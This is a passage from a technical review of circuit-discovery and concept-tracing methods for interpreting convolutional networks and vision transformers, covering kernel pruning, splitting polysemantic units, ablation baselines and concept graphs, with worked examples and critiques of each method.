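Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, applied this idea to single channels. They pointed out that the diagram of InceptionV1's car circuit does not show how much of the car unit's behaviour the circuit's three kernels preserve, or how the window, wheel and car-body units are built. They therefore searched every layer from the channel back to the image for a small set of kernels that reproduces the channel's activations.

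### The pruning problem

Let $f(\theta; x)$ be the activation of the chosen feature on image $x$, where $\theta$ is the list of all kernels in the network. The aim is to find a reduced list $\bar\theta$ that changes the activation as little as possible over $n$ images:

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\bar\theta\rVert_0\le\kappa,\quad \bar\theta_j\in\{\theta_j,0\}$$

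The first condition limits the circuit to $\kappa$ kernels, and the second requires each kernel to stay unchanged or become zero, which rules out retraining. Engineers usually retrain a network after pruning it to save computing time, but retraining could create a mechanism that the original network never had. Hamblin and colleagues remove single kernels instead of whole filters because each kernel corresponds to one line in a circuit diagram.

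Trying every combination is impossible, since there are more than $10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 kernels from 12,864. A program instead gives each kernel a saliency score, an estimate of how much the feature would change without it, and keeps the kernels with the highest scores. Hamblin and colleagues adapted three scores from earlier work on pruning. The first two are

$$S_{\text{ActGrad}}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{hw}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{hw}}\right|,\qquad S_{\text{SNIP}}=\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{u,v}\left|w_{uv}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{uv}}\right|$$

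ActGrad multiplies each activation $a_{hw}$ by its gradient. The activation is the value that a single kernel produces at one position of an $H$ by $W$ map, before the filter sums its kernels' outputs. SNIP multiplies each weight $w_{uv}$ of a $K$ by $K$ kernel by its gradient.

ActGrad and SNIP can give a kernel different scores because the kernel uses the same weights at every position. Suppose a kernel has a single weight of 1 and receives an input of 2 at each of two positions. Suppose also that the feature's derivative with respect to the kernel's output is 1 at the first position and −1 at the second. ActGrad takes absolute values before averaging, so its score is $(2+2)/2=2$. SNIP uses the gradient of the weight, where the contributions from the two positions cancel, so its score is 0.

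Both scores consider one removal at a time and assume that the feature changes at a constant rate. Suppose two kernels each add 0.9 to a total, and the feature is the smaller of that total and 1. The total is 1.8, so a small change in either kernel has no effect and both score zero, but deleting both takes the feature from 1 to 0. FORCE, the third method, prunes in steps and recalculates the SNIP scores after each one. If it deletes only one of the two kernels in a step, the total falls to 0.9 and the other kernel's score rises to 0.9, so FORCE is more likely to keep it. Hamblin and colleagues went from 12,864 kernels to 13 in ten steps, removing about half of the remaining kernels each time. They warn that errors can build up because each step compares the new circuit with the previous one, not with the full network.

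As a baseline, they also scored each kernel by the average size of its weights, ignoring kernels with no path to the feature.

### How few kernels are enough

They tested the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, InceptionV1 and ResNet-18, and on a second AlexNet trained with a penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero. They picked 60 filters at random in each network, from the third convolutional layer to the last. They calculated the scores from 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class, and pruned each circuit to 13 sizes, from 99 per cent of the relevant kernels down to 0.1 per cent. They measured success by the absolute correlation between the original activations and the circuit's activations on those images.

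The three gradient-based scores performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places, and all of them beat the magnitude baseline. This was true even in the penalised AlexNet, where training had already shrunk many unneeded kernels. A kernel with large weights may matter for the class scores but not for the feature in question, and weight size does not distinguish these cases. The extra steps of FORCE brought no clear benefit.

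Hamblin and colleagues then used ActGrad on all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of both AlexNets. In the penalised network, every feature still had a correlation above 0.99 when they kept half its kernels. When they kept 20 per cent or fewer, the correlations began to differ widely between features, though some features were still preserved with only 0.1 per cent. The penalty makes this network easier to prune than an ordinary one, but also less accurate (53.0 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 56.6).

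At the smallest sizes, many circuits had no unbroken path from the image to the feature. In the penalised AlexNet, this happened to 6 per cent of circuits that kept 1 per cent of their kernels and to 81 per cent of those that kept 0.1 per cent. Hamblin and colleagues gave such circuits a correlation of zero. A better search might have found a connected circuit of the same size, so these failures do not prove that the features need more kernels.

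Hamblin and colleagues had their clearest success with filter 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. A circuit of 13 of the 12,864 kernels before it produces activations highly correlated with the filter's original ones. The whole circuit fits in one diagram that runs back to the pixels. Its strongest connections appear to detect a magenta dot in the middle right of the receptive field, although the filter's ordinary feature visualisation suggests something far more complicated. The name "magenta dot" still depends on looking at visualisations, but the team generated these from the pruned circuit, so they depict the connections in the diagram.

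### Subcircuits for particular images

Because the scores depend on the images, the same procedure can find a smaller circuit for one kind of image. Hamblin and colleagues used this to study polysemantic units. A filter that responds to two kinds of object might detect a subtle property they share, or it might combine two separate computations. If it detects a shared property, a circuit pruned for one kind of object should also respond to the other.

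To find candidate filters in the penalised AlexNet, they took each filter's 300 strongest activations, at most one per image, and checked whether the whole layer's responses to those patches fell into clusters. Filter 9 in the fifth convolutional layer responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned one subcircuit for each of these two features, at 70 sizes between 50 and 0.5 per cent of the relevant kernels. This time they measured the difference between the original and pruned activations, because correlation is less useful when all the activations are high.

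At some sizes, each subcircuit preserved the filter's response to its own kind of image, terriers or cylinders, but not to the other. The two subcircuits shared most of their first-layer kernels and diverged in later layers. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues randomly split the combined images into two halves and pruned a subcircuit for each half. These subcircuits responded equally well to both halves and shared most of their kernels, so the separation comes from the difference between terriers and cylinders. A filter that responds to monkey faces and written text gave a similar result.

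The same method also divided filter 53 in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, which seems to detect one thing, concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues tested it with quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and rotations, most of which raised its activation. A subcircuit pruned for a single arc still responded to arcs of other sizes at that rotation, but not to arcs at other rotations. Two subcircuits pruned for different rotations shared less than a tenth of their kernels.

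Right-angled corners lowered the filter's activation, and subcircuits pruned for corners kept this inhibition. The filter thus adds up arcs and subtracts corners, which would help it respond to circles and not to squares. The corner subcircuits kept their response when the corner was rotated by 90 degrees. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that this follows from convolution, because a line detector responds to its line wherever it is, and sliding one edge of a corner along produces a rotated corner.

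The circle filter also casts doubt on the test for polysemanticity. Its subcircuits for different arcs barely overlap, yet most people would say it detects one shape. Separate subcircuits show that two kinds of image activate a unit through different connections, but the unit may still detect a single feature.

### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, similarly assume that each feature of a polysemantic unit has its own circuit, but they delete nothing. For each of the 100 images that activate a unit most, they calculate how much every channel in the previous layer contributed to the unit, using the product of activation and rate of change. They then group images with similar contributions across the channels.

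For example, suppose a unit adds up four channels, each with a weight of 1. A picture of a dog gives the channels activations of $(3,2,0,0)$, and a picture of a maze gives $(0,0,1,4)$. The unit outputs 5 both times, but the contributions come from different channels, so the pictures fall into different groups. Each group defines a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to the group it resembles most.

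Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the layer before the class scores in three ResNets. They used CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and captions, to measure how similar the image patches in each group were. Grouping by contributions gave more coherent groups than an earlier method that used the activations of the unit's own layer. One reason is that activations reflect everything in the picture. If a unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, a boat or an aeroplane in the picture also changes the layer's activations but has less effect on the contributions to the unit.

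In the 50-layer ResNet, splitting each unit's patches into two groups made them much more coherent for only a few hundred of the 2,048 units, which suggests that most units were not strongly polysemantic. The number of groups has to be chosen, and two was too few for some units, which seemed to have three meanings. CLIP is also an imperfect guide to what a unit responds to. One unit apparently responds to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and toy windmills, and CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills even though the unit may treat them as the same thing.

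Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turn such groups into real channels by deleting connections. One channel in a 50-layer ResNet is relevant to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". Let $A$ be the input it gets from channels that matter mainly for clocks, $C$ the input from those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and $B$ everything else. One copy of the channel loses the connections for $C$ and another loses those for $A$. Adding the copies counts $B$ twice, so a third channel subtracts it:

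$$(A+B)+(B+C)-B=A+B+C$$

Splitting a channel does not change the network's output. Across all the split channels, a new channel's activation averaged 114 or 125 per cent of the original on images of its own class, and $-9$ or $-21$ per cent on images of the other class. The method needs class labels, so it may work better in late layers, where features correspond more closely to classes.

A successor, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), removes that requirement. It finds the groups by clustering contributions, as in PURE, and divides any shared weight equally among the new units, so it needs no third channel. In the main test, on a vision transformer, the score for how similar a unit's top images are was 36.2 for the original units, 56.9 for the best rival method and 64.9 for DUNE. Bağcı and colleagues stress that their units add up exactly to the original, whereas a sparse autoencoder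 loses some information. This is useful for editing a network safely, but it is not evidence that the division is right, because any division of the weights, even a random one, adds up to the original. The case for these units depends on their coherence scores and the effects of editing them.

### Circuits for whole categories

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extend pruning from hidden features to AlexNet's 1,000 class outputs. For each class, they score every connection by activation times gradient and delete the lowest-scoring ones, first in the fully connected layers at the end of the network and then in the convolutional layers. They stop when a measure called circuit substitution accuracy falls below a threshold.

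The measure uses a hybrid that combines the class's output from the pruned circuit with the other 999 outputs from the full network. It is the share of the class's images that the hybrid recognises, minus the share of other images that the hybrid wrongly assigns to the class. Pruning can shift all of a circuit's outputs up or down, so a constant fitted for each circuit corrects for this.

On new images, the circuits averaged 47.5 per cent, compared with 52.3 per cent for the full network. Andrade and Konkle give an average sparsity of 45.3 per cent but do not say whether this is the share of connections kept or removed. Most pairs of circuits overlapped heavily, but some were largely separate.

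A companion poster, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, reports much smaller circuits. The median circuit needed 5.0 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score. The score often rose as pruning began, and typically peaked at 188 per cent of the full network's score, with a median of 13.3 per cent of connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that inhibition in the full network settles conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of this inhibition.

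Andrade and Konkle's measure of success may contribute to this rise. With 20 images per class, a circuit might recognise 12 of the 20 images in its own class and wrongly accept 200 of the 19,980 others. Its score would be $0.60-0.01=0.59$, even though most of its positive answers are wrong. A circuit that has lost its inhibition gives positive answers more readily, which raises the share of its own images it recognises a lot and the share of other images it accepts very little. The order of pruning could also contribute. Andrade and Konkle do not mention taking absolute values of the scores they use to rank connections, and if those scores keep their signs, pruning first removes the connections that lower the class's output.

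In either case, a circuit that scores 188 per cent of the original shows that a small part of AlexNet carries enough information to pick out a class. But the full network classifies images differently from the circuit.

### Matching the pattern but not the size

Hamblin and colleagues aim to keep a feature's activations the right size when they prune, but their main test uses correlation, which ignores size. If a feature's activations on three images are 1, 2 and 3, a circuit that outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has a correlation of 1. They also take the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit that outputs $-1$, $-2$ and $-3$ gets the same score.

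They argue that one can easily recover the original activations from the circuit's, but this is true only for a researcher, not for the next layer. If a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1.5)$, it fires for two of the three original activations and for none of the scaled ones. A high correlation therefore supports the claim that the circuit detects the right thing, but not that it could replace the original feature in the network. Measuring the difference in activation, as they did for the subcircuits, avoids this problem. Putting the circuit's output back into the network, as Andrade and Konkle do, tests more directly whether the circuit could replace the feature.

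### What to put in place of a removed part

Deleting a connection sets its effect to zero, which may be far from its usual value. Suppose 100 kernels each add 0.1 to a unit's total on every image, and the bias is $-8$. The total is $10-8=2$. Deleting half of these kernels lowers the total to $-3$, so the unit outputs zero, even though the deleted kernels carried no information about the image because their effect never varied. Replacing each deleted kernel's effect with its average keeps the total at 2.

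Researchers who study language models have compared several such replacements. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes zero as an arbitrary value that can take a model far from its normal states. The choice also affects how large a circuit appears to be. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), circuits needed more components to perform well when the removed ones output zero instead of their average. The main options are these:

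| Replacement | What the removed part outputs | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every image | May be a value the part rarely has |
| Mean | Its average over a reference set | Keeps any information that is constant across the set |
| Optimised constant | The constant that harms the task least | Needs training for each removed part |
| Resampling | Its value on another image, chosen at random | Needs many runs, which then have to be averaged |
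| Paired patching | Its value on a matched image without the feature | Someone has to make the pairs |

Averages also take computation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes them over 20,000 samples and uses them as starting values when training its optimised constants. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is a set of activations that the network produces on a real input. However, the replacement activations come from one image and the rest from another, and there may be no single image that produces the combination. Paired patching reduces this mismatch by using two inputs that differ as little as possible. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it for language models, where changing a word often gives a suitable pair. Image pairs take more work to make, for example by removing only the wheels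 from a photograph of a bus, and the editing may leave traces that the network detects.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that fixing a unit in a convolutional network at its average output did more damage than fixing it at zero. This is likely because of ReLU. A unit that outputs 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the tenth has an average of 1, which it never outputs, while 0 is its normal output when its feature is absent. A single kernel's effect on a total, however, does not pass through its own ReLU and may never be near zero, so the average may still be the better replacement when deleting kernels.

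### Spare copies

Removing a part also reveals little if another part can do the same job. Morcos and colleagues studied this in networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. They reasoned that training could lead a network to copy information into just enough units to withstand the usual losses. In small fully connected networks, accuracy hardly fell until they had removed a larger share of units than dropout had. Beyond that point, it dropped steeply in networks that had memorised random labels. Removing only a few units from such a network would have made those units look unimportant.

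A unit's preference for one class was a poor guide to its importance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing the more selective units tended to do less harm (a correlation of $-0.43$). Some of these units may have had duplicates, or the later layers may not have used them much. Removing one unit at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

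Removing units together can reveal parts that back each other up, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The last stage of a 50-layer ResNet has 2,048 channels, so it has more than two million pairs. Pruning avoids testing them all by removing many parts in order of their scores. But the scores can also miss parts that back each other up, as in the example with two kernels that add 0.9 each.

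### Enough, but not what the network uses

A pruned circuit can also work differently from the full network. Suppose a unit receives $+3$ through one kernel and $-4$ through another, so it outputs 0. If pruning deletes the second kernel, the unit outputs 3 and begins to affect later layers. The circuit may then reach the right answer through a unit that had no part in the original computation.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that shrinking a network while trying to keep its output the same can leave mostly units that were silent in the full network. They designed their program as a deliberate worst case. At each step it removes the least important of the units that are still active, never a silent one. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept a tenth of the units, about 69 per cent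 of which had been silent in the full network. For an earlier method used to find critical paths, the figure was about 8 per cent with its usual starting values, and the paths matched the full network's activity less closely when the starting values were random.

Their first remedy is to choose units by their contribution in the full network, since a silent unit contributes nothing. Hamblin and colleagues' scores treat kernels similarly, because a kernel scores zero on any image where it leads into a silent unit. But Hamblin and colleagues add up the scores over many images, and deleting inhibitory kernels can still activate a unit on images where the full network keeps it silent. They do not report how often this happens.

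Khakzar and colleagues also hold every unit outside the chosen pathway at the value it had for the same image in the full network. The remaining units then behave exactly as they did originally, so no inactive unit among them can become active. But the output for that image also stays the same whichever units are in the pathway, so this version cannot test whether the pathway is sufficient. It can only show how small changes to the image affect the output through those units.

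Even a circuit with no newly active units may be only one of several that would work. When Hamblin and colleagues rescaled their scores so that every layer had the same range, the share of kernels that their circuits kept in AlexNet's first layer fell from almost all to between 35 and 60 per cent. The rescaling helped some features and hurt others, so neither version was clearly right. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, make the same point about predictions, arguing that a network learns many decision rules and that any one of them may be enough for a given image. In one of their examples, a ResNet-18 was given only about 5 per cent of the pixels in a photograph of a dog. It still classified the breed correctly, and its confidence rose to 0.53, from 0.26 on the whole photograph. Those pixels were enough to identify the breed, but the lower confidence on the whole photograph shows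 that the network was also using the rest.

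## Evidence from tracing concepts across layers

A pruned circuit shows which connections are enough to produce a feature, but researchers still have to work out what information passes along them. Other methods start with parts that people can name, look for them in several layers, and measure how strongly the earlier parts feed the later ones. CRAFT does part of this by splitting a late concept into earlier sub-concepts, but it links the two only through the image crops they share.

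### Finding concepts in every layer

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, draw a graph for one class at a time. The nodes are concepts, arranged by layer, and each edge's weight measures how much one concept contributes to a later one. The method needs 50 images of the class and a choice of layers, but no concept labels.

The method uses divisive clustering, starting at the last chosen layer and working down. In each image, it groups positions with similar activations, which might split a photograph of a tow truck into the truck and its surroundings. In the layer below, it groups positions again, but only within each of those regions, so the truck might split into a cab and wheels. The regions shrink towards the input, much as receptive fields do. In a 50-layer ResNet, the average region covers 47.9 per cent of the image in the last stage and 4.2 per cent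 in the first. ACE, an older method that segments images by colour, gives regions of about 2 per cent at every stage.

The program then sets everything outside a region to zero, resizes the region to the network's input size, and runs it through the network up to the layer where it found the region. It averages each channel over all positions, groups the resulting lists into 25 clusters, and drops the clusters with too few members. The centre of each remaining cluster is a concept. The zeros keep a region's surroundings from influencing its activations, but they produce images unlike any in the training data. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by using crops.

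### Concept activation vectors and edge scores

A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's channel space that points towards a concept. The program finds it by training a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for the concept's regions from its activations for random images. The vector $V$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the concept's side. If a layer has two channels and the boundary is $3z_1+4z_2=10$, with the concept on the higher side, the vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$ after scaling to length 1.

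An older method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures whether a small step along $V$ raises a class score. Kowal and colleagues replace the class score with closeness to a later concept. Let $z$ be the earlier layer's activations for a region $x$, let $f(z)$ be the later layer's activations, and let $q$ be the centre of the later concept. The sensitivity is

$$S(x) = -\nabla_z \lVert f(z)-q\rVert \cdot V$$

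It is positive when a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activations closer to $q$. The edge score is the share of the later concept's regions, $M$, with positive sensitivity:

$$e = \frac{|\{x\in M : S(x)>0\}|}{|M|}$$

The paper omits the minus sign from the first formula, which would reverse the meaning, but its explanation makes the intended direction clear. Its pseudocode also counts a region only when $S$ exceeds 1, not 0.

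Suppose the later layer has one channel, $f(z)=2z_1-z_2$, and the centre is 5. A region with $z=(2,1)$ has $f(z)=3$. A step along $V=(0.6,0.8)$ raises $f$ towards 5 at a rate of 0.4, so $S=0.4$. A region with $z=(3,0)$ has $f(z)=6$, and the same step moves $f$ away from 5, so $S=-0.4$. If 30 of 50 regions have positive sensitivity, the edge score is 0.6.

The two regions respond identically to the step, but they count in opposite directions because they lie on either side of the centre. The problem is general because the centre is the average of the later concept's regions. If the layers in between were linear, the differences from the centre would cancel out, and usually about half the regions would count as positive, however strongly the earlier concept influenced the later one. In a real network, ReLU makes the rate of change vary between regions, so scores can differ from 0.5. Kowal and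 colleagues report only the scores that differ significantly.

Still, the average scores for edges leaving the first three stages of the ResNet are 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48. The average for edges into the class score is 0.92, but the program calculates those scores with the original TCAV formula, which has no centre. Kowal and colleagues attribute the stronger late edges to more class-specific features, but at least part of the increase may come from the change of formula.

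The evidence is stronger for the concepts than for the edges between them. For 50 classes, Kowal and colleagues picked one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted increasing amounts of its vector from the activations. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. They tested the edges less directly, by averaging each concept's edge scores over all paths to the class and comparing that average with the class score the network gives the concept's regions on their own. The two were positively correlated in every network tested. However, each path includes the final edge into the class score, which could produce the correlation even if the edges between hidden layers were meaningless.

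### Visual words and transition probabilities

Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, had already built a graph by counting which patterns occur together. They describe the activations at one position with a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as coming from $K$ overlapping clouds in the space of channels:

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\, G(x\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

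Here $\pi_k$ is the share of positions in cloud $k$, $\mu_k$ is the cloud's centre and $\Sigma_k$ describes its spread. Konforti and colleagues call each cloud a visual word. The program assigns each position to its most probable cloud, so a position has only one word even if it contains several features.

To link a later word $s$ to an earlier word $t$, the program looks at the earlier positions that feed into $s$ and computes

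$$\text{score}(s,t)=Q_t\,\log\frac{P(t\mid s)}{P(t)}$$

$Q_t$ is the number of times $t$ occurs at those positions in the images under study. The transition probability, $P(t\mid s)$, is the share of positions feeding into $s$ that hold $t$, and $P(t)$ is the share of all positions that hold $t$. Suppose "stripes" makes up 5 per cent of all positions but 20 per cent of those feeding into "rope". If "stripes" occurs 6 times, its score is $6\log 4\approx 8.3$. If "grass" makes up 30 per cent of all positions and 33 per cent of those feeding into "rope", it scores only about 1.9 even if it occurs 20 times. Starting from the predicted class, the program keeps the few highest-scoring words in each layer.

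Konforti and colleagues built these graphs for a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and for VGG-16 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. A graphics card could not hold enough words for all of ImageNet, so they modelled one class together with the classes that the network confuses it with. To check the words, they trained a linear classifier on how often each one occurs in an image. With 50 words from the last layer of the 20-layer ResNet, the classifier's error was close to the network's own 8.8 per cent. The words therefore keep most of the information about the class, but this is partly expected, because they were fitted with class labels to do so. The evidence for the links is a set of example graphs that look sensible.

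### Tracing one image backwards or forwards

A graph for a whole class may not fit a particular image. In *Deeply Explain CNN Via Hierarchical Decomposition*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use gradient-based activation propagation to find the lower-layer features that support a decision at any layer. Repeating this from the prediction down gives a hierarchy of evidence for that image, without retraining the network or changing its design. Kowal and colleagues object that the method explains only single images and ignores superposition.

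A backward trace can find only evidence that bears on its starting point. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, work forwards instead, using channels as parts. They start from root channels, whose activation for the image ranks in the top 1 per cent across the data set. For each root, a program scores every channel in the next layer in two ways:

$$S_{NS}(i)=\frac{\max(0,\;a_i-\hat a_i)}{\sum_m \max(0,\;a_m-\hat a_m)},\qquad S_{SF}(i)=\frac{|T_{\text{root}}\cap T_i|}{|T_{\text{root}}|}$$

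The neuron sensitivity score, $S_{NS}$, compares channel $i$'s normal activation, $a_i$, with its activation after the program sets the root to zero, $\hat a_i$. The semantic flow score, $S_{SF}$, is the fraction of the root's top-activating images, $T_{\text{root}}$, that are also top-activating images for channel $i$. Suppose zeroing the root lowers the activations of two channels by 3 and 1 and raises that of a third by 2. Their sensitivity scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the first channel shares 4 of the root's top 10 images, its semantic flow score is 0.4.

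The program keeps a link when the sensitivity is unusually high for that layer and the overlap is above average. It then repeats the search from each linked channel until no more links qualify. Every root starts its own circuit, so one image gives several. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17, including circuits that seemed to represent sky, flags and a clock. Using the top 10 per cent of activations instead of the top 1 per cent would give more circuits, some less relevant to the image, so the number of circuits does not measure how many concepts the network found.

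The overlap rule also favours circuits in which one concept persists across layers. In a circuit for a peacock, for example, the first channel responds to blue tones in general and later ones to blue scales and blue decorations. In a ResNet, skip connections may account for part of this continuity. Line detectors may share few of their top images with the curve detectors they feed, so the rule could remove a link that Cammarata and colleagues showed to be important.

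To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues set their channels to zero and measured the average class score over 100 ImageNet images. They compared this with zeroing the same number of channels chosen at random or from outside the circuits:

| Network | No channels zeroed | Circuit channels zeroed | Random channels zeroed | Channels outside the circuits zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
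| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain channels that the network needs. But each circuit starts from a channel that is unusually active for the image. A random channel may be nearly inactive, so zeroing it would change little. A comparison with equally active channels would show how much the links add. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are faithful, but they did not test whether the circuits could produce the class score with everything else switched off.

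They tested the links separately in the last block of the 50-layer ResNet. Removing links with high sensitivity scores lowered performance, and adding them back raised it. A gradient-based method by Rajaram and colleagues did slightly better on this test.

In a user study, 33 participants rated the circuits 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering its different concepts. Seventy per cent agreed that the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome. These ratings show that people find the circuits plausible, but not that the network uses them.

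### How concepts change with depth

These graphs can suggest how a concept forms, which a class score cannot. In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", concepts of wheels and asphalt in the eighth convolutional layer feed into a concept of a wheel on the road in the ninth. The last layer has one concept for tow trucks and another for their surroundings, such as road, trees and people, and both have strong edges to the class. The network may therefore be using the surroundings as well as the truck to identify the class.

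Kowal and colleagues found a similar pattern across networks. When they analysed every layer, the number of concepts peaked at about 20, between 30 and 40 per cent of the way through the network, and fell to about two by the end, usually the object and its background. The exact numbers are less believable than the decline with depth, because the peak is close to the clustering's maximum of 25 and the rule for dropping small clusters is more lenient in some layers than in others.

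Konforti and colleagues, however, found that the words in their small ResNet stayed local and diverse even in the last layers, where the receptive fields cover the whole image. They concluded that the final decision combines several dissimilar words from different parts of the image. The results are compatible because Kowal and colleagues average over large regions, while Konforti and colleagues describe single positions.

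Newer work also finds simple concepts in early layers and complex ones in late layers. In a 121-layer DenseNet, *FaCT* (2025) finds concepts such as red dots and curves in an early layer and baby faces and ping-pong balls in a late one. Many of its concepts are shared across classes, which a graph built from images of one class cannot show. *ConceptFlow* (2025) estimates how concepts pass between filters in neighbouring layers. For the digit 7, a vertical stroke and a curve lead to a cornered shape and then to the digit. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) finds a small set of concepts in each layer and scores how much each one contributes to concepts in any later layer.

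### Finding the layer where an error begins

Kowal and colleagues used their graphs to study a photograph of a tricycle that a 50-layer ResNet classified as a rickshaw. They built a graph for each class, divided the photograph into regions, and matched each region to the nearest concept in either graph. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the network's four stages onwards. The network also mistook a church for a vault. The door matched a church concept, but the area around it matched vault concepts, again from the second stage.

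These errors may not have begun in the second stage, because matching a hood to a rickshaw's hood is not yet an error. The network may have recognised every part correctly but given the hood too much weight in its final layer. Kowal and colleagues state in a caption that the network wrongly focused on the hood from the second stage onwards, but in their main text they say only that the rickshaw concepts may have caused the mistake. They could test this by subtracting the hood concept in the second stage, as they did when validating their concepts, and checking whether the prediction changes to "tricycle".

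Konforti and colleagues traced how VGG-16 misclassified a picture of a pineapple as a swing. In the highest layer they modelled, the most influential words looked like a vertical rope, sand and foliage. The rope word came mainly from vertical stripes in the layer below, which came from isolated vertical lines and, lower still, from green and bright vertical edges. If the picture contains such lines, the early layers detected them correctly, and the error begins only when the network treats a line as a rope. A 50-layer ResNet classified the same picture correctly, and its graph has words with clear pineapple features.

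They located an error more precisely in a fully connected network with six layers, where a single word describes a whole layer's activity. One picture of a car followed a plausible path as far as the third layer, then moved to a cluster of trucks because the car's unusual rear looks like the front of a truck. It stayed on the truck path until the end. This shows where the picture's activations began to resemble those of trucks, but it doesn't show whether moving them back to the car cluster would correct the answer.

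Kwon and colleagues intervened on an error in which a 50-layer ResNet classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. They took the circuits for the photograph from the last block, then zeroed or doubled the channels in each circuit. The score for "schipperke" rose most when they zeroed a circuit for soccer balls or doubled one for black objects. This is better evidence of a cause than a match between concepts, but a higher score does not necessarily change the prediction. Because they studied only the last block, the test also cannot show whether the problem started in an earlier block.

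### From a link to a cause

A link in one of these graphs can be strong even when the earlier part does not cause the later one. This happens most easily when links are measured by transition probabilities. Cows often stand on grass, so a word for grass often occurs among the positions that feed into a word for cows. The link would be strong even if every weight from the grass-detecting channels to the cow-detecting ones were zero.

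Gradients depend on the weights, but they describe only the effect of a very small change in the activations, so they can miss parts that compensate for each other. A concept activation vector adds another uncertainty. The classifier used to find it may separate wheels from random images partly by the grey of the road, in which case a step along the vector changes the representation of both the wheels and the grey.

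Setting a channel to zero is a real intervention, but a chain of links tested this way can still mislead. Suppose a channel $A$ feeds two channels, $B_1=A$ and $B_2=A$, and these feed a third:

$$C=\mathrm{ReLU}(B_1-B_2+1)$$

$C$ equals 1 for every value of $A$. With $A=1$, zeroing $A$ lowers $B_1$, and zeroing $B_1$ lowers $C$ from 1 to 0, so both links have positive sensitivity. The circuit omits the inhibitory link from $B_2$ because the score counts only decreases. If the remaining links also pass the overlap rule, the circuit runs from $A$ through $B_1$ to $C$, even though $A$ has no effect on $C$.

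Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, show what a stricter test looks like, though in vision transformers. Their parts are attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and MLPs, each of which adds its output to a running total that later parts read. For every image $x$ they have a version $\tilde x$ from which software has removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. Let $r_u(x)$ be the output of part $u$. The input to a later part $v$ is then

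$$\text{in}_v=\sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the circuit keeps the link from $u$ to $v$, and 0 if it does not. A program goes through the links one at a time and removes a link when doing so hardly affects the target score. Each removal leaves the earlier ones in place, so the program tests each link as part of the remaining circuit.

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the links classified images of their target class almost perfectly. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many links for similar accuracy, and a simpler gradient-based method did little better than removing links at random. Gradients were therefore a poor substitute for intervention in this transformer, unlike in Kwon and colleagues' small test on the last block of a ResNet. However, Żukowska and colleagues measured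 accuracy only on images of the target class, so a circuit that assigned every image to that class would also score perfectly.

Their steering experiments are more convincing. They studied attacks in which someone adds a misleading word to a picture, found the circuits that respond to the word, and suppressed the word's effect along those circuits. When the added text was large, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Random circuits of the same size did not give this result.

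The method does not identify what passes along each link, because a whole attention head or MLP may carry many concepts. It also does not find a unique circuit. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different images, the two circuits shared only 60 to 80 per cent of the links found in either one.

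## Evidence on whether whole networks divide into modules

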